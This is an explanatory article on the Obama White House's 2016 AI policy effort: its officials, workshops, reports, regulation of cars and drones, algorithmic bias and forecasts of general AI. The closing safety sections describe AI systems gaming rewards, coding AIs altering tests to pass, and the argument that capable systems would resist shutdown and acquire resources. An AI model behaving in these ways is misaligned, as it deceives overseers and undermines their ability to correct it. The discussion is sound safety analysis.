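# The Obama White House's 2016 work on artificial intelligence: the officials, the workshops and the three reports

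## The officials, their offices and the public workshops

In 2016, Barack Obama's last full year as president, a small group of White House officials began working out what the US government should do about artificial intelligence (AI). Between May and July they held five public workshops with universities and research associations. They also asked the public for written comments, set up a committee of federal agencies and published three reports. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) (the October report) came out on 12 October and covered policy on subjects from self-driving cars to weapons. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (the research plan) came out with it and set priorities for government-funded research. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (the December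 report) came out on 20 December and covered jobs and wages.

### Why AI reached the White House

Computers had quite suddenly become good at recognising what is in a picture. In ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs, the best entry's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. The National Science and Technology Council gave these figures in the October report and attributed the progress to three things that built on each other: huge collections of data from businesses, social media and government; learning methods that could use them; and faster computers. This was one measure in one contest, and the council claimed only that machines had passed people in "some aspects of image recognition". Companies were already rebuilding their products around the same methods. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said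 in 2016 that machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of having programmers write them, was making the company rethink everything it did.

The White House had also been working on related questions for two years under the heading of big data. In May 2014 it published *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, and the president's council of science advisers published *Big Data and Privacy*. Both raised the concern that organisations would use data to make serious decisions about people without anyone being able to check that the decisions were fair. The October report raised almost the same concern about AI, which makes sense, since the new programs learned from the same data.

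### Offices that could advise but not regulate

Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology, including federal spending on them. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which federal departments and agencies coordinate their science policy and agree on research goals. The US Chief Technology Officer, a post Obama created in 2009, works inside OSTP and advises on how the government uses and encourages new technology. The separate Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) gives the president economic analysis, and its chair acts as the president's chief economist.

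None of these offices can write a rule that binds a company. Congress has given that power to departments and regulators, such as the Department of Transportation for cars and drones. OSTP has more influence over the government itself, through the budget and interagency meetings, but even there it mostly has to persuade. The wording of the October report reflects this. Wright and Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report*, counted 23 recommendations in it, the first of which merely encourages public and private institutions to examine whether they can use AI for the good of society.

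### The people

Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer, announced the effort and co-chaired the new committee of agencies. He was a computer security specialist who had taught at Princeton since 1993, and he joined OSTP in May 2015 (Huber, 2015, *Felten Joins White House as Deputy Chief Technology Officer*). He retired from Princeton in July 2021, according to CITP, the technology policy centre he founded there. He is now chief scientist of Offchain Labs, a blockchain company he co-founded.

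Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to the chief technology officer, was the committee's executive secretary. Her White House portfolio covered AI, robotics and intelligent transport, according to *Terah Lyons*, a profile by the think tank CNAS. She later became the first executive director of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies founded with civil-society groups. Since January 2024 she has run AI policy at JPMorgan Chase, according to MIT Technology Review's *Terah Lyons*.

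The other co-chair, Michael Garris, came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, where he spent 34 years working on AI, pattern recognition and biometrics (identifying people by physical traits such as fingerprints and faces). He advises SCSP, a think tank on technology and national security. SCSP says he was chief technical adviser to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and now works for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government.

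Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, and John Holdren, the director of OSTP, signed the October report's covering letter. Smith had been a vice president at Google for eleven years, according to MIT School of Architecture and Planning's *Megan J. Smith*. Vital Voices' *Megan Smith* describes shift7, which she founded and now heads, as a company that works on social and environmental problems. Holdren trained in plasma physics and made his career in energy policy and nuclear arms control. None of the books he lists in *CV of John P Holdren* (2026) is about computing. He ran OSTP from March 2009 until Obama left office, then returned to Harvard. He became professor emeritus there in July 2026 and still co-directs a programme on science and technology policy.

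Jason Furman chaired the CEA from August 2013 to January 2017, after several years as one of Obama's economic advisers. His council supplied the October report's estimates of which workers automation would affect most, and he spoke on the same subject at the New York workshop. Harvard Kennedy School now lists him as a professor of economic policy.

Of the six, only Garris had made a career in AI research. The NSTC described the workshops as a way for officials to learn from experts and the public, which makes the others' lack of research experience less of a problem.

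### From the May announcement to the public comments

Felten announced the plan in a post on 3 May 2016, which Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reprinted. He wrote that a series of breakthroughs, after years of slow progress, had brought momentum and money into the field. He expected AI to help doctors, teachers and drivers but also to remove some jobs, and he warned that AI systems can "behave in surprising ways". He promised four workshops and a public report later in the year.

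The same post introduced the committee of agencies, formally the NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the AI subcommittee), which was to meet for the first time the following week. Under its charter, it was to help agencies coordinate, to offer technical and policy advice, and to monitor progress in government, industry and research. Felten added the more practical aim of getting agencies to use AI to improve their services in the administration's remaining months, perhaps through pilot projects.

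Twenty departments and agencies joined, along with seven White House offices. The members included the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Department, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Education. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was not a member, and neither was any other independent regulatory commission. The regulators of cars, aircraft and medicines were represented only through their parent departments.

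OSTP co-hosted every workshop. These are the five in the October report:

| Date (2016) | City | Title | Other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | AI, Law, and Governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington | AI for Social Good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Future of AI: Emerging Topics and Societal Benefit | Stanford University |
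| 28 June | Pittsburgh | AI Technology, Safety, and Control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and Economic Impacts of AI | National Economic Council, New York University |

Some accounts give four workshops and others five because the Palo Alto session was not in the original plan. The list that Inside Privacy (2016) published the day after Felten's post has only the other four. OSTP added the session later, as part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit at Stanford. A government notice of 27 June still referred to four workshops, although the Stanford one had taken place four days earlier. By September, Felten and Lyons were writing of five events.

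The Washington workshop was about uses of AI that companies might have little reason to pay for. The Computing Community Consortium co-hosted it, and Wright and Hager of the consortium listed its themes as cities, the environment, health and public welfare. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave one keynote, and Lynn Overmann of OSTP gave the other, on AI in criminal justice. Researchers described software that tracks whales by recognising individual animals in tourists' photographs.

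The organisers of the New York workshop asked speakers to keep to the next five to ten years and to five subjects: inequality, labour, financial markets, health care and ethics. Two of the companies with most at stake, Google and Microsoft (through its research arm), helped to pay for this discussion of their products' effects on society. The Pittsburgh workshop dealt with the technical side of making AI systems safe.

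More than 2,000 people attended the public events in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. The outside hosts also arranged separate meetings or conference sessions around each workshop, and government staff attended them.

People who could not attend the workshops could comment in writing through the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which came out on 27 June with Lyons as the contact. It listed eleven topics. The first four repeated the themes of the original workshops, and most of the others concerned research: the biggest gaps in the science, the training of specialists, useful data sets, and prizes that might speed up applications. Comments were limited to 2,000 words and due by 22 July. Felten and Lyons (2016) published the 161 responses on 6 September.

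That number slightly overstates the response. In the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which collects the responses, one person wrote three of the first seven, and numbers 12 and 13 are the same student's comment, word for word. A few are jokes, but many people wrote in earnest, and they disagreed sharply, above all about jobs. An anonymous truck driver predicted that AI research would automate truck driving and told the government to "heed this warning or suffer the consequences". Chris Nicholson of Skymind, an AI company, was nearly as alarmed. He pointed to 3.5 million truckers and more than 5 million people in related jobs whom driverless trucks would affect, expected the government to do too little for them, and suggested looking at a basic income.

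Castro and New (2016) argued the opposite in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. According to FedScoop's *Experts*, they wanted OSTP to dispel the "alarmist myths" that AI would raise unemployment or wipe out humanity. IBM, in its response, expected AI to create new companies and jobs. MIRI, a research group that takes the danger to humanity seriously, also made a submission. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI called the October report "very promising" because the report recommended research on the longer-term risks.

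The respondents were self-selected, so their comments are a poor guide to public opinion. This matters a little because the October report cites a "general consensus" of commenters against broad regulation of AI research or practice.

### The Frontiers Conference

On 13 October, the day after the October report came out, Obama went to Pittsburgh for the White House Frontiers Conference, a one-day event that the White House hosted with the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. OSTP's chief of staff, Cristin Dorgelo, called the choice of city "simple", and the University of Pittsburgh attributed it to the amount of AI research there. The White House expected more than 700 participants, according to Campus Technology's *President Obama Talks AI, Space Exploration and More at Carnegie Mellon U* (2016).

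AI was one of five tracks at the White House Frontiers Conference. The programme in the White House's *ICYMI* (2016) divided the day into personal, local, national, global and interplanetary "frontiers", which covered health, cities, AI, climate and space respectively. The AI speakers included Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind ImageNet, and Denis McDonough, Obama's chief of staff. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU, Pitt To Host Obama, White House Frontiers Conference* (2016) lists sessions on the challenges of AI, good practice in industry and "AI for Good".

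Much of the talk was about useful things AI could already do. Pittsburgh Magazine's *5 Things I Learned About AI at President Obama’s Frontiers Conference* reported on Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University, who described how AI speeds up decisions after disasters, and on Stefano Ermon of Stanford, who was using satellite images to map poverty. Li and Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, complained that too few Americans were studying the subject, and Moore joked that in 2036 the country would see its last president who was not a computer scientist.

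The industry panel brought together Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM, all founders of the Partnership on AI, which Lyons would later run. Wall Street Daily's *White House Prepares for Rise of the Machines* (2016) quotes Yann LeCun of Facebook, who said nobody knew how to get machines to pick up common sense by observing the world. He described that as one mountain to climb and said "we don't know how many mountains are behind it".

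Obama himself said little about AI. In *Remarks at the White House Frontiers Conference at Carnegie Mellon University* (2016), he mentioned it by name twice, once to praise Pittsburgh's laboratories and once to thank the people in the room for putting it to good use. He then joined a panel on medicine. He announced more than $300 million in federal and private commitments, which Campus Technology broke down as $165 million for technology in cities, $70 million for brain research, $50 million for small satellites and $16 million for precision medicine, with no separate amount for AI. Obama also issued an executive order on space weather, but he never issued one on AI.

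## The October report on regulation, fairness and government use of AI

In the October report, the National Science and Technology Council addressed 19 of its 23 recommendations to federal bodies. Two of these were for the Department of Transportation, three were for the AI subcommittee, and the rest were for agencies in general, the White House or the government as a whole. The other four were for social and public-policy institutions, industry, universities and schools, and the AI and safety professions. None of the 23 recommendations was for Congress to pass a new law or create a new regulator, and none would have required a private company to do anything.

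### Starting from existing rules

Many products that use AI, such as cars and aircraft, already had a regulator. The council wanted these regulators to deal with AI themselves, and its advice to them comes down to four steps:

1. Ask which risks AI adds to the product and which it reduces.
2. Ask whether existing rules already cover those risks.
3. If they do not, adapt them.
4. If the changes would raise costs or slow down useful inventions, look for ways to avoid this without making the product less safe or the market less fair.

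The first step means a regulator has to count the deaths a self-driving car might prevent as well as those it might cause. The second means anyone who wants a new rule first has to find a gap in the existing ones.

Most public commenters likewise wanted agencies to adapt existing rules instead of regulating AI broadly. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked for "permissionless innovation", meaning people should generally be free to try a new technology without getting approval first.

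The method works only if regulators understand the technology. An agency without experts could easily decide that its rules cover a risk when they do not. The council therefore told agencies to bring technical experts into regulatory decisions at the senior level, and to borrow people from universities and elsewhere through existing exchange programs.

### Cars and drones

The National Science and Technology Council's main example was the Department of Transportation, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. The council said experts agreed that automated cars would eventually be safer than human drivers and might prevent most of the tens of thousands of deaths on American roads each year.

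Showing that a particular car had reached that point was much harder. About one person dies for every 100 million vehicle miles driven on American roads, and the council called matching this rate "a formidable challenge". It did not calculate how much testing would be needed to show that a car had matched it. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers, its chance of covering N million miles without a death is about e^(−N/100), which falls to 5 percent at around 300 million miles. A company would therefore need some 300 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

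Deaths are this rare because people cope with most of the unusual situations they meet. For example, a skilled driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash, although the traffic code forbids it. A machine-learning system is more likely to handle such a case correctly if its training data include a similar one, so developers need records of unusual events. Commercial airlines had ways to share such records, but the car industry had nothing comparable. Only fatal accidents were consistently reported, and states and localities collected data on other accidents in different ways or not at all. Without data on crashes and near misses, developers had to drive many more miles to establish that a system was safe. The council recommended that the department work with industry on sharing data. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but not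 near misses.

The two agencies applied the method differently. The FAA had a binding rule, which took effect on 29 August 2016 and allowed widespread commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds for the first time. The drones could fly only by day, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. The FAA planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety came in, and in 2021 it allowed some flights over people.

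For cars, the department published the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which was mostly guidance, on 20 September 2016. It gave manufacturers a 15-point safety assessment and gave states a model policy that separated state from federal responsibilities but left states room to experiment. It also reviewed NHTSA's existing powers, such as exempting unusual designs from some rules so that they could be tested and taking unsafe cars off the road, and discussed new powers the agency might seek.

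A drone operator needed permission before flying, while a carmaker mostly had to worry about what NHTSA would do afterwards. A panel at the Frontiers Conference disagreed about which approach was better, according to FedScoop's *Experts praise White House AI report but split on regulation*. Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher on the digital economy, did not want a slow government approving a fast-moving technology. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought someone had to approve AI that acts physically in the world. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon was "appalled" that Tesla had tested self-driving features with real people on the road, resulting in at least one death. He was partly concerned with protecting innovation, because a few horrible early mistakes could make society give up on AI for years.

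Lisa Hayes of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that defends internet users' rights, called the Tesla example "a bit of a red herring" because cars with human drivers have proportionately far more accidents. Nobody could have known this in 2016, at least for deaths. A death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles to measure, so one death was very little evidence, and the shared data that might have helped did not exist.

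### Bias that nobody intended

The four steps were for products that might injure people. AI was also helping to decide who got a job, a loan or bail. On these uses, the National Science and Technology Council began by explaining that developers with the best intentions can produce biased systems, because they may not understand the systems well enough to prevent it. The council was correcting a common assumption that a program would be biased only if its developers were.

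The report used an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. A website wants to remove accounts with false names, so it trains a program on a large set of names. The program learns that a unique first name is more likely to be false. This is generally true, because people who invent names often choose fanciful ones. But a small ethnic group with its own first names will also have many that appear only once in the data, so the program may wrongly flag its members' real names.

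To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that 99,500 people in a majority share 1,000 first names, and that 500 people in a minority choose from 1,000 names of their own. If everyone picks at random, each majority name appears about 100 times, and almost nobody in the majority has a unique name. About 60 percent of the minority do, and the program flags all of them. The two groups have the same number of names to choose from, and the data represent both in their true proportions, so the minority does worse only because it is smaller.

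In its comments to OSTP, CDT had asked for high-quality data sets and better tools to diagnose bias. Better data would help where the old data are incomplete or record past prejudice, as when an employer trains a hiring program on its own past choices. It would not help the people in Hardt's example, who need someone to check the program's errors group by group. That is closer to CDT's request for diagnostic tools.

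The council also favoured testing. It described a photo-captioning program that had labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla" although it was accurate on a high percentage of all photos. The overall score hid the problem, which a separate check of how the program labelled faces might have revealed. At the Pittsburgh workshop, Moore advised developers to list the bad outcomes that could occur and write tests for each. Outsiders can do some of this testing by giving a system made-up cases that differ in one detail and comparing the results.

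The most serious examples came from criminal justice. Workshop speakers often cited a ProPublica investigation of May 2016, which presented evidence that a commercial program's scores for defendants' risk of reoffending were racially biased. Some judges were using such scores in bail and sentencing decisions, and some prison officials were using them in parole decisions. Several speakers wanted more openness about the AI that public bodies use. One compared such AI to a government agency, which receives power from lawmakers because of its expertise but still has to follow due process and accept oversight.

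The report recommended that federal agencies using AI for important decisions about individuals take "extra care" to ensure that it works and is fair, and verify this with evidence. It also recommended that agencies giving grants to states and cities for such systems review the terms, so that anything bought with the money is sufficiently transparent and comes with evidence that it is effective and fair. Neither recommendation applied to private banks or employers. The second was probably more useful, because state and local governments run most American courts, police forces and prisons. The White House could not tell them which software to use, but agencies could attach conditions to federal money.

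Even an agency that wanted to comply would have had trouble knowing what to measure. Crawford and Calo (2016), who had helped to organise the workshops, pointed out in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that hospitals and courts already used AI although there were no agreed methods for assessing its lasting effects on people. They wanted researchers to study, for example, whether predicting crime from old records leads police to patrol poor or marginalised areas too heavily, which testing the software alone cannot show. AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) similarly objected to treating unfairness as a technical fault that engineers can fix once.

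### The government as a user

Some agencies were in a much better position than others to use AI. The National Science and Technology Council compared the National Institutes of Health, which had a research budget of more than $30 billion, with the Department of Labor, which helps people find work and had a research budget of $14 million.

The council described a "digital tutor" that DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, had funded to teach navy recruits to run computer systems. In an evaluation, its graduates frequently outperformed navy specialists with seven to ten years of experience, both in written tests and on real problems. In early pilot projects, civilians who trained with it seemed more likely to get well-paid technical jobs. The council admitted that nobody had yet confirmed these results in independent randomised trials and that such tutors were expensive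 to build. It suggested that the government explore setting up DARPA-like organisations in other fields, as the Department of Education had already proposed for schools. It also wanted agencies to publish more data for training AI and to share good practice among their AI staff.

The council expected AI to do some of the slow expert work of finding and repairing cybersecurity flaws. In August 2016, DARPA had held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems competed to do this without human help. AI systems also needed protection, so the council told AI and security specialists across the government to consult each other.

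The armed forces already had stricter rules than carmakers. A 2012 Defense Department directive required senior officials to review and approve any weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force by itself, before formal development and again before use. The directive neither banned nor encouraged such weapons. In international talks, the United States insisted that all weapons must comply with humanitarian law, which forbids attacks that target civilians or would harm them excessively. It was more doubtful about the demand for "meaningful human control", a term the council dismissed as undefined. The council recommended that the government finish a single policy on autonomous weapons for all its agencies.

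### Too much trust in industry?

Most early reactions were friendly. Hayes called the report "terrific" and thought existing rules were a good starting point. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, was relieved that the White House did not want broad regulation, but complained that the reports neglected entrepreneurs. *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from the privacy group EPIC, highlighted the council's call for open and understandable systems. EPIC was already in court over drones and self-driving cars.

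Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017) were more critical in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, which compared the October report with two others from 2016, by committees of the European Parliament and the British House of Commons. They praised the American workshops and research plan but thought the White House relied too much on companies, which will tend to put their own goals first. They described adapting old rules to AI as fitting "new round pegs into old square holes". They also found the advice on fairness vague, because the council called for transparency without recommending a specific way to achieve it, and for unbiased data without saying who would decide what counts as unbiased. They did not think it was enough to apply existing humanitarian law to weapons.

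Critics were right that the report was vague. "Sufficiently transparent" could mean almost anything, and nobody would have checked whether an agency had taken extra care. Their claim that the report left things to industry is weaker, at least for cars and drones, where the council relied on agencies that could recall a car or ground an aircraft. Cath and colleagues themselves noted that the report never explicitly mentions self-regulating groups such as the Partnership on AI. The criticism about industry is stronger where no agency was clearly in charge, as with software that ranks job applicants.

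The European committee was bolder, proposing a European agency for robotics and AI, a register of smart robots and possibly compulsory insurance. But it concentrated on robots and did not explicitly cover AI without a body, so its plan would have done little for a defendant with an unfair risk score. The British committee wanted a standing commission to develop principles for AI, but otherwise preferred light regulation, as the Americans did. Like the October report, both documents only made recommendations. Cath and colleagues proposed an independent international council on AI and data ethics, which would also only have given advice.

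### What happened to the recommendations

The White House carried out one recommendation ten weeks later, when it published the December report on jobs. Others took years. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies are run, told agencies to test AI that affects people's rights or safety before using it. The council had asked for roughly this in 2016, but it is hard to give it much credit after more than seven years. The Trump administration replaced the instructions in April 2025 but kept a testing requirement for "high-impact" uses. The Defense Department revised its weapons directive in 2023, but the directive still covers only that department.

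The idea of leaving regulation to existing agencies also continued under the next president. In January 2020, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) invited public comment on draft guidance to agencies about regulating AI (*Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum*, 2020). EPIC (2020) objected that the guidance covered only private companies, and asked OMB to extend it to the government's own systems and to ban secret profiling.

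Since then the emphasis has moved towards the fourth step, lowering costs. OSTP later asked the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI, whereas in 2016 the council had told regulators to ask first whether the rules protected people well enough. EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* rejected OSTP's question, arguing that existing laws are a necessary protection.

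The larger change is in how the federal government treats the states. In 2016 the council wanted to use federal grants to make states show that their AI was fair. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 that covered decisions such as hiring and lending, including those by private companies, which the council's two fairness recommendations had left out. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also used federal funding to discourage states from regulating AI. It cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

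Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The new version relies mainly on notifying people, and EPIC says it drops many important safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation can override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly regulating AI.

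By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law to settle the matter. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described a bipartisan draft in June. The draft, called the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still apply their general laws and regulate businesses that use AI. In November one of the sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast expects her proposal to matter more once Democrats take over the House in January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill would still have to get past a president who prefers light regulation.

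## General AI, safety and the federal research plan

Self-driving cars and risk scores are examples of narrow AI, the National Science and Technology Council's term for systems that do one kind of task. In the October report the council also discussed general AI, a notional system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Some people feared that such a system would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until humans could no longer understand or control the result. The council doubted that this was likely, or even possible. It argued as follows:

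1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the right policies are almost exactly the same whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The fears should therefore have little effect on current policy.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second claim, because a government doesn't have to choose between two beliefs that call for the same policies. The date matters mainly because the right policies might differ sooner if general AI is closer.

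### Was general AI decades away?

The council relied on what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, and on the field's history of excessive optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. Researchers had also made little progress in decades of trying to turn narrow systems into general ones, because each application seemed to need its own methods.

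Professional bodies mostly agreed. The Association for the Advancement of AI wrote in its public comment that most researchers were sceptical about "superintelligent AI", according to extracts collected by MIRI, the AI safety research group. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery thought such AI was decades away and might never come.

In the covering letter to the October report, Holdren and Smith wrote that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years, meaning by 2036. The evidence in the report was weaker than this suggests. According to one of its footnotes, expert opinion on when general AI would arrive ranged from 2030, only 14 years away, to centuries later. The council also cited a survey in which half the AI researchers who responded thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040.

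These are hard to reconcile. Suppose a researcher in 2016 gives general AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, with the same chance each year if it hasn't already arrived. The chance by 2036 is then 1 − 0.5^(20/24), or about 44 percent. If the yearly chance instead starts at zero and rises steadily, it is still about 38 percent. The council warned that the survey's predictions were highly uncertain. But it also cited a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and this counts against a confident "not for decades" as much as against Simon's prediction.

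MIRI instead argued in its submission that, because nobody knew when the breakthroughs would come, researchers should start on the safety problems straight away.

The "very unlikely" in the covering letter's forecast was badly overconfident, although the forecast still has ten years to run and people disagree about whether any system in December 2026 meets the council's definition of general AI. The "broad chasm" the council saw between narrow and general AI has mostly gone. A single language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians.

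### Would the same policies do either way?

The council thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems AI already had, while also funding research on longer-term ones. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, went further at the first workshop and argued that there was ample time to deal with general AI later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, reported his remarks and added that many of the near-term issues the speakers raised would also need solving for general AI to be beneficial, which is close to the council's view.

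Even the people most worried about general AI mainly asked for research. MIRI advised against broad regulation. Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four research topics, including how to stop a system from resisting being switched off.

Some commenters did want policies that made sense only if the fears were at least partly justified. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who co-founded a centre for studying risks to human survival, asked for a permanent body to concentrate on long-term issues. In his response, which the Office of Science and Technology Policy published, he accepted that general AI might be decades away but thought this was a poor reason to wait, because officials would always have something more pressing to do. The AI subcommittee, which was supposed to watch for general AI, also had to coordinate agencies and help them use AI in their daily work.

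MIRI worried that developers who feared losing a race might cut corners on safety, so it wanted governments to encourage them to cooperate, perhaps across countries. A government that worried only about biased software and car crashes would have much less reason to encourage cooperation, and might want its own companies to win. None of the council's 23 recommendations dealt with races between developers.

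Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, attacked the claim more directly in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He thought the council had given weak advice on transparency because it underestimated AI. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to look for powerful AI systems around the world, much as it looks for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

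Policies have since diverged in roughly this way. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The dispute over whether states may require developers to disclose risks and undergo outside audits is also partly about catastrophic harm. The council's claim holds up best for research, since a tool that explains why a model rejected a loan application may also help explain why another model deceived its users. It is weakest for institutions and international agreements, because these take years to build and a government that waits until general AI looks close will start late.

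### Obama's view and the plan to watch for general AI

Obama took much the same position as the council in an interview that *WIRED* published the day the October report came out. He guest-edited the magazine's November issue and chose to talk about AI with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, according to MIT News. MIRI reported that Obama said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If it took three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

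The National Science and Technology Council made three recommendations for monitoring progress in AI. The AI subcommittee should follow developments, keep a list of milestones and report regularly to senior officials, and perhaps to the public. The government should also follow AI progress in other countries. Companies should keep the government informed of their progress, including any milestones they were likely to reach soon. The council suggested surveying experts repeatedly, running forecasting tournaments in which people earn money for accurate predictions, and looking for trends in publications and patents.

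Most of these methods depend on researchers publishing their work. In 2016 commercial laboratories usually did, but the council warned that competition could make them more secretive, which would make monitoring harder and might alarm the public. Laboratories did become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used, citing competition as one reason. By 2026 the leading developers also had stronger models than those they had released.

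The council could only ask companies to share information, and the companies with the most to report had the strongest commercial reasons to withhold it. Biden's order made part of this request a legal requirement for just over a year.

### Which milestones AI has reached

At the workshops, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was getting close. The researchers gave three kinds of answer, because they disagreed about how general AI would be achieved.

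Some people expected narrow systems to gradually take on broader and less structured tasks. Their example of a milestone was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. No robot can do this in 2026. AI has broadened much further in computer work, where agents often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Others expected researchers to merge the field's separate methods, so the milestone was a single method that could do work that once needed several. AI has clearly reached this milestone. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a design for neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the brain). Developers used it first for translation and then for images, speech, computer code and the shapes of proteins, most of which previously had their own specialised methods.

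The remaining milestones were solutions to particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one task to another. The council imagined a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and then learns much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. AI has passed this milestone too. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt many new language tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. Current models can usually do all the tasks in the council's example on request.

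An official who waited for the housecleaning robot would have had no warning. The robot was an odd example, since the council defined general AI by cognitive tasks and a robot must also handle objects well. Listing several kinds of milestone was a sensible protection against choosing a poor one. But the council never said what the government should do once AI reached a milestone, so even perfect monitoring would only have produced a report to senior officials.

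### The safety workshop

Housework also supplied the main examples at the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control. Several speakers referred to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. Its first author, Dario Amodei, then at Google and now the head of Anthropic, spoke at the event. The paper describes five ways in which a cleaning robot could go wrong:

- It knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster.
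- It games its reward. If it earns points for seeing no mess, it may cover the mess or switch off its own vision.
- It cannot check every decision with a person. It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it can ask the owner only occasionally.
- It experiments dangerously, for example by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- It learns to clean a factory floor and then uses the same habits in an office, where they may be dangerous.

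In its comments to OSTP, MIRI quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why the same kind of error could become much more serious. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and a system's objective includes only *k* of them, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because it loses nothing by doing so and may gain a little. The robot's objective includes dirt but not vases, so it will sacrifice any number of vases for a slightly cleaner floor. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both would help with almost any task.

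The US Chamber of Commerce missed this point in its comments. It dismissed fears of rogue AI because they rested on the assumption that machines could become conscious and develop a will of their own. Russell's argument requires only a capable system with a slightly wrong objective, and developers already see mild versions of the problem. For example, AI systems that write software have sometimes altered the tests they were supposed to pass instead of fixing the program.

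The cleaning robot is good evidence that research on present problems can help with later ones, within limits. A developer can let a robot break a few vases and learn from the mistakes, but Andrew Critch of MIRI argued that nobody should develop a superintelligent machine by trial and error. He thought researchers needed the habits of computer security, where people search for ways to defeat their own systems.

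The workshop's other theme was engineering. The National Science and Technology Council described fields such as bridge building as passing through three stages. First, talented amateurs work by intuition, then skilled practitioners sell products and follow rules of thumb, and finally trained professionals rely on established theory. In 2016 machine learning was still "as much art as science". Speakers wanted AI developers to learn from work on aircraft and power plants how to make a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The council therefore recommended that AI specialists, safety specialists and their professional societies work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering.

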